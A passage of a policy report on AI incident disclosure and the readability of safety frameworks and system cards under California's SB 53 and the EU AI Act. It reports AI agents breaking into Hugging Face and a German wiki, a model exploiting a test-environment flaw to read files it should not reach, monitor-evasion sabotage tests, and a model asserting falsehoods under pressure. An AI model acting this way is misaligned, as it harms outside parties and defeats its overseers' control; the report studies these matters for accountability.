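Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own agents were responsible. People at other AI companies pressed it for details, and by 24 July it had promised a technical report "for everyone" but given no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report came out on 26 August, with an outside assessment by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still left some matters undisclosed.

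So the public learned about the incident from the victim, the company responsible, and two groups to which that company had given access. SB 53 required none of these disclosures. The availability view sets the lowest standard of the three, and the law did not meet it for this incident.

The voluntary disclosures were useful but had clear limits. OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood to an 18-day period from 26 June, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At its request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Those questions matter most for holding a company to its framework. In October, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for more information about the security of its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

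OpenAI's first announcement also shows why the wording of a voluntary disclosure matters. The company wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But according to California's lawsuit, OpenAI also claims to have learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. Both statements could be true if OpenAI noticed strange activity on its own network without realizing where it led. Still, someone who read only the announcement would probably have concluded that OpenAI had caught its agents on its own.

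Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also entered outside companies' systems during tests, and by September Google had confirmed the same about its own. Another case, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki in May, became public only because outside researchers found it. KQED asked how often models in development have gone rogue at companies that decided not to disclose it, and concluded that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer. California requires companies that are hacked to reveal data breaches, but it has no equivalent rule for AI companies whose models hack others.

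### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI would define such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise its confidential information.

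This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and it sensibly does not require an injury. But it is narrow. The hijacking of a public wiki might not count if the agents took nothing confidential, and a model that deceived its developer without leaving the company's network would not count either. The proposal, as Constantin describes it, also does not mention telling the public. If California simply added these incidents to its existing system, companies would report them to the Office of Emergency Services, and the records exemption would apply to those reports.

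Arnold and Llerena would go further and have companies report, before anyone is harmed, unexpected events that indicate advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that reveal a safety or security failure. They would also give agencies power to investigate, because officials often don't know which details they need until something has happened. Most of this would help governments first, but Arnold and Llerena would also let governments pass information to the public where appropriate.

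### What Europe's AI Office receives

The European system gives the regulator much more, because the AI Office receives the unredacted Model Report. The public gets at most a summary, and the code does not require companies to describe what they removed. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, so qualified people can read what it receives.

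Incident reporting follows the same pattern. Article 55 of the AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody is hurt. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), the OpenAI case was reportable under the Act, but future cases may not be. One possible gap is that Article 55's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

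A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported their incidents to the AI Office before these became public, according to an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. This seems to conflict with Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had heard of the OpenAI incident from a blog post. Perhaps one of them was mistaken, but Benifei may not have known what the AI Office knew. If so, the reports were kept secret even from a politician who had led Parliament's work on the law.

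In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had judged the documents they voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. By 6 December, the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

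The accountability view explains this system well, at least for regulators, but the public sees much less of it. After the German wiki case, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Knowing that the report exists helps people check whether OpenAI did its duty, but it doesn't help them understand the risk.

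### How much secrecy the reasons justify

California's constitution requires the legislature to justify any new limit on public access to official records. The justification in SB 53 is that publishing the confidential reports could endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident". This is a good reason for some secrecy, because an incident report may describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

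The risk of helping attackers doesn't justify keeping everything secret indefinitely. Most of the danger in describing a flaw passes once it is fixed, and many facts are harmless from the start. People can learn that a company lost control of a model during a test, how long the company took to notice, and whether anyone was hurt, without learning how to repeat the attack. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published general accounts while they were still investigating. But the exemption from the records law covers whole reports and has no end date. A rule that let the office delay publication and remove dangerous details would protect against attackers almost as well.

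Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding internal-use summaries, which may reveal to competitors what a company is building and how well it works. The legislature did not give this reason for the records exemption, although it did require the state to leave trade secrets out of the yearly report. Even so, the state could publish how many developers had assessed their internal models, and how many of those had found a higher risk than the year before. These counts would be unlikely to reveal trade secrets, and it would be especially informative to learn that no developer had done an assessment.

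Supporters of confidentiality can also argue that companies are franker in private. A company that expects its report to be published will have lawyers write it, and may prefer not to look too hard for problems. Arnold and Llerena add that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose most attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Requiring every company to report confidentially would at least remove that disadvantage.

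There is little evidence of how strong this effect is for AI. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). American aviation offers an encouraging example. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, removes identifying details, and publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database. Anonymity would be harder to preserve with so few AI companies, but the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should give companies less reason to be guarded.

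Frankness with the state also has to be weighed against what outsiders contribute. After the Hugging Face attack, academics, skeptics and employees of rival companies asked how secure the test environment had been, whether the task had pushed the models toward cheating, and how quickly OpenAI had noticed. Arnold and Llerena consider this discussion invaluable to the investigation. The Office of Emergency Services could have asked the same questions, but its reporting form requires only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use.

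## What companies have published and how much of it a reader can use

The public mostly gets safety frameworks and system cards, and companies had published many of both by the middle of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, with grades from a panel of seven experts. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The table covers the five American companies in the index and adds OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which came out six days before the cutoff but is not on the institute's list of frameworks.

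| Company | Document | Latest version, June 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | March 2026 | Compliance with SB 53 and other rules |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Voluntary policy on extreme risks |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Compliance with SB 53 and the EU code |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 | OpenAI's own approach to severe risks |
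| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Misuse, automated AI research, models with the wrong goals |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | 7 April 2026 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control |

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document for the new laws. Google, Meta and xAI may rely on the frameworks in the table or on others. The xAI version dates from about six weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, so there may well be a newer one.

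None of these documents is hard to reach. OpenAI's is a PDF linked from a short news post. Anthropic's is on a "trust portal", which at first showed the pages as images, with no easy way to download the file or copy its text. The documents aren't especially long either, and a patient person could read OpenAI's or Meta's in an evening. OpenAI's has 20 numbered pages, and the institute cites passages of Meta's as far as page 38.

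These documents mostly address specialists. OpenAI's document opens with the company's mission and then lists the laws that the document satisfies, without a summary for non-specialists. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does open with an overview, but its first sentence is about severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", a legal term from the AI Act. The nearest thing to a lay introduction is the post in which Anthropic announced its compliance framework. It lists the dangers covered, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, in one sentence, but doesn't say how worried Anthropic is about any of them.

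### Two frameworks for one company

Anthropic wrote in that post that the compliance framework is for SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains its voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) makes the same distinction between its two documents and calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation.

The companies have a good reason for this. An attorney general can enforce promises made in the statutory framework, so a careful lawyer will want that document to be short and cautious, and will want the more ambitious promises somewhere else. But this confuses readers, because anyone who takes one document for a company's whole policy will misunderstand it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In its Frontier Governance Framework, the figures are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion.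 Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, but its Responsible Scaling Policy does not, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The split between compliance frameworks and voluntary policies also weakens the duty to justify changes. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 requires a company to explain a material change to its frontier AI framework. If that means the compliance framework, changes to the voluntary policy need no explanation. Anthropic had welcomed SB 53 because it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic did make this change openly, by publishing the new version, but it doesn't seem to have done so because of SB 53.

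### OpenAI's summary for Europe

The Frontier Governance Framework is also OpenAI's public summary under the EU code, so at least one such summary exists. (Mistral, which signed the code too, had no public safety framework in June 2026. That may be allowed, given the code's conditions for publication.)

Parts of what OpenAI has published are quite readable. For each main danger, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability and gives examples. On biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier when it gives people with basic technical training real help in making a known threat. OpenAI calls this "meaningful counterfactual assistance", measured against the tools available in 2021, but a reader can still follow the idea. At the third tier, a model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous agent, or carry out the whole process itself with the right equipment.

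The document does not give the tier that any current model has reached, so a reader learns what OpenAI would count as dangerous but not how dangerous its products are. That information belongs in system cards. OpenAI confusingly writes that it records its results in a Model Report and that California's law calls these "Transparency Reports", although only the Californian report has to be public. It adds that it publishes "details" in system cards, but does not say how much of the report they contain.

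OpenAI makes few firm promises. All three sentences in the section on outside experts use "may": OpenAI may ask experts for input, this may include independent evaluators, and OpenAI may also rely on published research. Harmful manipulation, a risk on the European list but not the Californian one, has no tiers because OpenAI's approach to it is still "exploratory". Most of the tiers for loss of control are also exploratory.

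One of the firmer statements concerns security: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." This means OpenAI runs its models in closed environments with limited connections to the outside. Two months after OpenAI published that sentence, its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The statement may still have been accurate, since "by default" allows exceptions and the passage is about threats from insiders. But a layperson probably would not have understood it, and a specialist had no way to check it.

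### Five questions about Claude Sonnet 5.5

Companies publish most of their information about risk in long documents called system cards. The card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentator's digest of it. Anthropic offers the model to the public as Fable and to selected users as Mythos, a less restricted version.

Anthropic also publishes short summaries of its cards on a web page called the Transparency Hub, where it offers to turn "comprehensive technical assessments into accessible highlights" (Anthropic, 2026). Few developers' accounts of catastrophic risk are likely to be easier to read, so the page is a generous test of how much a reader can use. A reader who can't find an answer there has to search the card. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model from September 2026, is typical.

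| Question | Where the answer is | In what terms | Answered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong? | In the last part, after politics and honesty | The model acts in ways Anthropic did not intend, does the work of large research teams in dangerous fields, or helps people make chemical or biological weapons | Mostly; nothing on help with cyberattacks |
| How likely does Anthropic think it is? | Last part | "Low" for unintended behavior; no estimate for weapons | Partly |
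| What is Anthropic unsure of? | Last part | Incidents during cybersecurity testing "made us less certain" | Partly |
| Who outside the company checked? | Nowhere in the entry | | No |
| What changed since the last model? | Throughout | Results next to those of Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes |

Anthropic says plainly that it assumes a person with basic technical training who wanted to build a known chemical or biological weapon could get real help from Sonnet 5.5, and it uses automated filters to block such requests. Anyone can understand that, and many people would be surprised to learn it about a product on general sale. But earlier in the entry, the same assumption appears as "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". The next sentence is "Autonomy threat model 1 is applicable to Claude Sonnet 5.5", which the entry does not explain.

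The gap on cyberattacks probably comes from the two-framework problem. The last part of the entry follows the Responsible Scaling Policy, which leaves cyberattacks out. Yet SB 53 lists them as a danger, and the incidents that reduced Anthropic's confidence happened in cybersecurity tests. The cards do cover the subject, but the layperson's version of the Sonnet 5.5 card leaves that coverage out. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a digest of Anthropic's November card, shows that the card has a whole chapter on cyber risk.

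In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from unintended behavior from "very low" to "low". Its entry for Sonnet 5.5 gives the reason, which is more than the state laws require, but doesn't identify the incidents. The entry also describes a test of whether the model could secretly do something harmful during an assigned job without an automated monitor noticing. Sonnet 5.5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. When the monitor couldn't, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded more often than the previous Sonnet but less often than Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's stronger model. The entry gives no figures for this comparison, but the entry for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, reports success rates of 49% for Opus 5.5 and 6% for Haiku on one such test. A reader who combines the two entries can infer only that Sonnet's rate was below 49%, if it took the same test.

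The missing answer on outside checks matters most, because a layperson who cannot judge a test can at least ask whether someone independent ran one. SB 53 makes large developers publish how far outside evaluators took part, so the information should be in the card. According to Mowshowitz, section 2.3.6 of the November card contains a report by METR. In the executive summary of the Fable and Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Whether or not that rating is right, people would want to know that an outside tester saw the incident.

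The comparison with the previous model is the easiest part to use. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight kinds of misleading behavior and about the same on the eighth. It scored the same or higher on three automated tests related to weapons, where higher scores are a cause for concern. Anthropic gives both results in ordinary language.

None of this is due to the new laws. Anthropic (2025) already had such a page in June 2025, with the same promise of accessible highlights, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The page shows that a developer can explain catastrophic risk fairly plainly with a manageable burden. It also shows what a company may leave out when no one has specified what a plain explanation must contain.

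Summaries can also be wrong. The executive summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on 9 June, rated the risk from unintended behavior as "low", while the body of the card rated it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June, so for sixteen days anyone who read only the summary saw a higher risk rating than the one in the body.

### What "low" means

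A third document, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), gives the reasons for the rating. The overall assessment of the risk from unintended behavior is on page 71, after an argument of eight numbered claims. Most of the claims express probability in words. Claim 3 is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe and widespread bad tendencies that Anthropic has missed. Claim 6 is that, if they do, something is "somewhat likely" to stop them from causing a catastrophe.

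Suppose a reader combines the two, using invented numbers. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, then the chance that the models have such tendencies and nothing stops them is 5% × 40%, or 2%. If the words mean 1% and 80%, the chance is 1% × 20%, or 0.2%. Both readings are reasonable, but the first gives a risk ten times as high as the second. The calculation also ignores the other routes to disaster that Anthropic considers. So a reader who goes from the Transparency Hub to the card to the Risk Report understands much better why Anthropic thinks the risk is low, but not how low it is.

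Anthropic may have no better numbers. Refusing to put a percentage on an unprecedented event is defensible, because a made-up figure would look more precise than it is. But the company could add a comparison or a range to "low", or say plainly that it can't put a number on it. Saying so would be useful to the public and take no extra work.

The Risk Report goes beyond SB 53 in one respect, by including a section on how it covers unreleased models. The law mostly leaves that subject to confidential summaries.

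### What a readability score can measure

There is a standard way to measure how hard a text is to read, and it needs no readers. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which researchers developed for the US Navy in the 1970s, estimates the American school grade that a person would need to have reached:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Two sentences from the executive summary of the Fable and Mythos 5.1 card together have 49 words and 103 syllables, counting a hyphenated word as one word and numbers as people say them. In the first, Anthropic lists kinds of misconduct that its monitoring did not find, such as "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test) and "oversight evasion". The second is the one about the outside partner.

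Grade = 0.39 × 24.5 + 11.8 × 2.10 − 15.59 ≈ 18.8

That is well into graduate school. The two sentences on the Transparency Hub that define alignment risk and explain why the rating rose have 48 words and 82 syllables, for a grade of 13.9, or about the second year of university. Sentence length is almost the same in both passages, so nearly all of the difference comes from the Hub's shorter words. Two sentences are a tiny sample, and whole documents could score quite differently. Even the Hub's version is above the level of most American adults, about a third of whom have a bachelor's degree.

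The formula is good for catching bad writing, but its score can't show whether anyone understands the passage. "CB-1" has three syllables and would barely affect the result, though it means nothing to a newcomer. "Low" has one syllable and is the hardest word in the Hub's passage, for the reasons above. The formula also doesn't measure truth or completeness. "The model is safe" gets a grade of 0.7 whether or not the model is safe. If a legislature set a maximum grade for risk summaries, companies could meet it by splitting sentences and leaving out whatever was complicated.

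### What researchers have measured

Several groups study these documents, but they mostly check whether information is there.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows how the scoring works. Anthropic gets its point for disclosing how it acquires training data because the Claude 4 system card has a passage on web crawlers, data from contractors and data from users who opted in. A trained scorer found the passage and could tell that it answered the question. The indicator doesn't measure whether one of those users could do the same.

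The Future of Life Institute grades more broadly, on 37 indicators in six areas. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. The ten indicators behind those grades include whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions, reports serious incidents or has signed the EU code. None of them measures whether people understand what the company publishes. For safety frameworks, the highest grade was Anthropic's B−. The institute found that the frameworks "have weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The grades are averages of experts' judgments, and the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. The institute also has a cause to promote, though that doesn't make the comparison less useful.

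One evaluation does score comprehension. AIAL, a Dublin research group that works on AI accountability, rates the summaries of training data that the AI Act requires. This duty is separate from those in the safety chapter, but the problem is the same. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the whole document 85 out of 100 for accessibility and 67 for comprehension. It gives the general information section 50 and 91, so part of a short document can be hard to access but easy to follow. The scores come from AIAL's own evaluation, not from a sample of the public.

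Nobody appears to have published a study in which ordinary people read a system card or a safety framework and then answered questions about it. Developers also don't seem to publish how many people open these documents or how much they read. Researchers could easily test comprehension by giving one group a system card and another the Transparency Hub's entry, allowing each half an hour, and asking both the five questions above. Until somebody runs such a test, all claims about how well the public understands these disclosures, including the pessimistic ones, are inferences from the documents.

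Opinion surveys don't show whether the laws improve public understanding. The survey of 1,500 Californians cited in the state's frontier AI report asked whether people felt worried or excited. A person can be very worried about AI without knowing that developers publish anything, and the laws could make people's worries more accurate without changing how worried they are. To detect that, a survey would have to ask factual questions, such as whether any model on sale can help make a biological weapon, and repeat them over several years.

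### Whether someone else can do the explaining

One answer is that the public doesn't need to read system cards, because other people do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve companies. The Future of Life Institute gives nine companies letter grades, which anyone can understand, although the full report behind them is more than 120 pages long.

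Specialists also find things that lay readers would miss. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* pointed out a restriction on using Fable 5 to develop other advanced AI models. The post calls this the damaging part of the safety story and notes that it was "under the fold" in the system card. Two days after the card came out, Anthropic added a note to its changelog about the earlier description of these safeguards. The timing doesn't prove that critics caused the revision, but it does show that someone was reading the text closely and that it was worth doing.

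However, the people who read every card tend to write for others who do. The digest of the Fable 5.1 card is meant to be broadly readable but "assumes some familiarity with system cards". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an earlier post in the same series, says it will "gloss over the things that did not much change". This is sensible for regular readers, but it leaves out the most important facts for a newcomer, such as a serious danger that has not changed since the last model. Anthropic's cards also do this to some extent. Mowshowitz says the alignment risk section of the November card gives its update "as a delta", meaning a list of changes to an assessment published elsewhere.

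AI systems can help readers more than an official plain-language summary can, because readers can ask them follow-up questions. They are also much better at this than when legislators debated SB 53 in 2025. A resident of Sacramento can now give a 200-page card to a chatbot, ask what could go wrong and how likely it is, and then ask what "CB-1" means. The chatbot can also answer in Spanish or compare two companies' cards. This may do more to meet the *intelligible* condition than any drafting rule.

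The digest of the Fable 5.1 card recommends that readers who find something confusing ask "Fable, Opus or Sol". But Fable 5.1 is the model the card assesses, so a reader may want to check its account of its own dangers. In the same card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. A reader who just asks for an explanation applies no such pressure, so the answer will probably be fine, but asking a rival company's model as well is an easy precaution.

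More basically, a summary can't include what the company left out. If a card omits how long the outside testers had, even the best chatbot can only point out the omission. That would help somewhat, because most laypeople wouldn't know to ask. But the chatbot can't turn "low" into a number, recover redacted text, or report on an assessment the company gave a state office in confidence.

A developer is not responsible for an outside summary of its documents. If it published a plain summary in its own name, an attorney general could hold it to that summary under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. But if a chatbot tells a reader that a risk is negligible when it is listed as low in the developer's card, the developer has said nothing false. The chatbot may also give different readers slightly different answers, none of them on record.

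## Laws that require readers to understand, and whether their wording would work here

Chatbots and reporters would have less to explain if developers had to write for the public. Laws in several other fields require companies to write for laypeople. These laws show how legislators word a requirement when they want readers to understand what companies write, and some are old enough to show whether the wording works.

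### Naming the reader

In 1963 the car maker Studebaker closed a plant, and 6,900 workers lost some or all of their retirement benefits. *Making Employee Health Benefits Understandable* (Switzer, 2021) traces the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) of 1974 to that closure. ERISA requires benefit plans to give their members a summary "written in a manner calculated to be understood by the average plan participant" (govinfo, *Summary plan description*). Under a Labor Department regulation, reprinted by J. J. Keller (2024), whoever writes the summary should also consider how educated the plan's typical members are. A summary that is lawful for a plan covering accountants could therefore be unlawful for one covering fruit pickers.

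The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, instead prescribed a writing style. Its rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), requires "plain English principles" in a prospectus, the document that describes an investment to buyers. Companies must use short sentences, everyday words and the active voice, put complex material in tables or bullet points where possible, and avoid jargon and multiple negatives. The rule covers only the cover pages, the summary and the section on risk factors, so the rest of the prospectus can stay technical.

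Two European laws are broader. Article 12 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to explain what they do with people's personal data in an "intelligible" form, "using clear and plain language". The Dutch data protection authority enforced this general wording in 2021, when it fined TikTok €750,000 because the app's privacy statement for Dutch users, many of them young children, was in English.

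The EU's 2014 clinical trials regulation is the closest precedent for AI risk. Whoever runs a drug trial must submit a summary of the results, normally within a year of the trial's end, along with a second summary "understandable to laypersons". An annex lists ten things the lay summary must cover, including side effects and how often they occurred. Both summaries go into a public database. Trial results are technical and often uncertain, so the EU legislators kept the specialists' summary and added one for laypeople.

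California's privacy regulations also require companies' notices to be "easy to read and understandable to consumers". A legislator who wanted the same for frontier AI could have used that wording as a model.

### What the AI Act does for businesses

The AI Act requires some information to be understandable, mainly to businesses. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must supply instructions that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers", meaning the organizations that use the system. Under Article 53(1)(b), the developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build products on it information that gives them "a good understanding" of what the model can and can't do. Article 55, on systemic risk, contains no similar duty toward the public.

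Article 55 doesn't require companies to publish a document, so a standard of clarity would have nothing to apply to. The EU's legislators may therefore never have considered how clearly such a document should be written. Lawyers often infer that if a law includes a requirement in one place and omits it in another, the omission is probably deliberate, but the lack of a clarity standard in Article 55 doesn't show that the legislators decided against public understanding.

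The EU AI Act requires clarity in provisions that give laypeople information. Article 50 requires that people be told in a "clear and distinguishable manner" that they are talking to a machine. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that organizations make about them using AI.

The inference is stronger for the code of practice, because its drafters did create a public document, the summary of the Model Report. They could have applied Article 13's word "comprehensible" to it, but they asked only for a high-level description.

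These laws also differ from the frontier AI laws in what readers can do once they understand.

| Law | Reader | What the reader can do with the information |
|---|---|---|
| ERISA | Members of a benefit plan | Choose and claim benefits |
| SEC plain-English rule | Investors | Buy, hold or sell |
| GDPR, Article 12 | People whose data a company uses | Object, withdraw consent, have data deleted |
| Clinical trials regulation | Laypersons | Learn what a trial found, perhaps discuss it with a doctor |
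| AI Act, Article 13 | Organizations that use a high-risk system | Use it properly, notice errors |
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) | Companies that build on a model | Design safer products, meet their own legal duties |

In nearly every row, the law tries to help readers make a decision about their own affairs. A Sacramento resident who understands the risk of an AI-assisted attack has no comparable decision to make. A more charitable explanation of why SB 53 names no reader, then, is that its drafters may have cared about the public but overlooked disclosure law's usual tools because there was no individual choice to inform. A legislature can still require a lay summary in such cases. The clinical trials regulation does, although most people who read about a drug trial will never take the drug.

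### Whether the wording works

The best-known case against such laws is *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. They argue that disclosure works only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it well, and people then read it, understand it and use it, and that all of this rarely happens. A single document can be too long to absorb, and even a short one competes for attention with every other disclosure a person receives. Plain language might help with the length of a document but not with the number of them. They also doubt that anyone can simplify a complicated subject without dropping what matters, and they think people facing an unfamiliar choice mostly want advice.

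Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that legislatures keep passing these laws because disclosure looks like action, costs the state almost nothing and offends few people. The history of SB 53 is uncomfortably similar, since the bill kept its publication duties but lost most of the provisions that cost money.

Simplification also did poorly in a direct test that Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton published in 2016. They showed people privacy notices, some of them simplified according to recommended practice. The simpler versions had little or no effect on what people understood or on how much personal information they would share. However, people usually want to get past a privacy notice, whereas someone who opens a page about AI risk has presumably chosen to read it.

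In *Promise & Peril of Plain English*, Tucker and Xia (2023) measured the results of the SEC's standard across every summary prospectus that American mutual funds filed between 2010 and 2020. The SEC created this short document for ordinary investors and told funds to write it for someone "who may not be sophisticated in legal or financial matters". The funds wrote at a college level or above, and their summaries got longer over time. Funds with good past returns tended to write more readable summaries, while riskier funds' summaries were harder to read.

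So compliance was worst where investors most needed it. The riskier funds may have been hiding something, or they may have held more complicated investments, and a statistical association isn't enough to tell which. Because every fund had to follow the rule, the figures also don't show how much worse the writing would have been without it. Tucker and Xia measured how hard the texts are to read, not how well investors understood them. Still, a developer whose new model did badly on a weapons test would have the same reasons to write an obscure summary as a fund with a risky portfolio.

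Litigation is a problem for ERISA's more flexible standard. Switzer notes that courts often read a plan summary as any layperson would, without considering who the plan's members are. An employer that leaves out an exclusion may have to pay the claim, so employers include everything. In 2005, a Labor Department advisory council found that summaries that followed the rules and were drafted to reduce legal risk often failed to explain the plan. Employers then explain it on websites and in enrollment leaflets, which members can't always rely on in court. AI developers have begun to divide their documents in a similar way, separating careful legal commitments from the readable explanation.

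Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more optimistic. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), they studied eighteen disclosure policies and found that some worked well. These policies put information in front of people when they were already making a decision, in a form they could use on the spot. The organizations that had to disclose then noticed the change in people's behavior and improved. A standard example is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to post hygiene grades in their windows since 1998. Diners need no training to avoid a C. (Early research credited the grades with a large fall in food poisoning, but Daniel Ho and colleagues disputed this in 2019, so even the model case is shakier than it used to look.)

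One failure in the book resembles AI risk ratings more closely. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government introduced a color-coded scale for the threat of terrorism. "Orange" clearly meant that the threat was high, but most people couldn't tell where the threat was, what it was, or what to do about it. A developer that rates a catastrophic risk as "low", without saying what would make it "moderate" or what would follow if it were, gives readers about as little useful information.

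Disclosure can also change what companies do even when few laypeople read it. Fung, Graham and Weil count American mortgage-lending rules as a success. Banks had to report where they lent, and community groups used the figures to press them to lend in neighborhoods they had avoided. More recently, WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court credited studies in which mandatory reporting of companies' own greenhouse gas emissions cut those emissions by about 7% to 8%. Investors and managers probably account for most of that reduction. These results favor the accountability view of the AI laws, because they suggest that a legislature can get much of what it wants from disclosure without making it readable to everyone.

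### Unsettled science and misleading summaries

A good writer can explain a pension plan because the plan has rules. Catastrophic AI risk is harder to explain because experts disagree about what the tests show. If nobody knows whether a high score on a written weapons plan means that an attack is likely, it is unclear what a layperson is supposed to understand.

A developer can partly answer this by saying plainly that it does not know. The harder problem is that people misread words for probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the climate, uses "very likely" to mean a chance of at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people took the phrase to mean a much lower chance, even with the panel's definitions available, and that printing the figures beside the words helped. So readers may misjudge the size of a risk even when a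 summary is short, honest and free of jargon, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

A duty to give a percentage could also backfire, because a company with no good estimate would have to invent one.

The second objection is that plain summaries mislead because they leave things out. Wiedenbeck (2017), in *Reducing the Burden and Increasing the Effectiveness of Mandated Disclosures*, points out that ERISA requires information to be both usable and correct. These requirements can conflict, as they did in *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (US Supreme Court, 2011), where a misleading statement did harm because it was easy to understand. The insurer CIGNA had told its employees that a new pension plan would "significantly enhance" their retirement benefits, although it left many of them worse off.

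The Court held that employees could not enforce a summary as though it were the plan, partly because companies would then write their summaries in legal language instead of keeping them simple. But it left judges other ways to help employees misled by a summary. Tucker and Xia see the same problem in finance, and they want the SEC to clarify when a fund is liable for leaving a risk out of its summary if the full document includes it. Without some protection for reasonable omissions, careful lawyers will include everything in the summary.

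Because of these two objections, "write plainly" would be a poor rule on its own. But they don't justify leaving things as they are, since long technical documents can mislead people too.

### What American free-speech law allows

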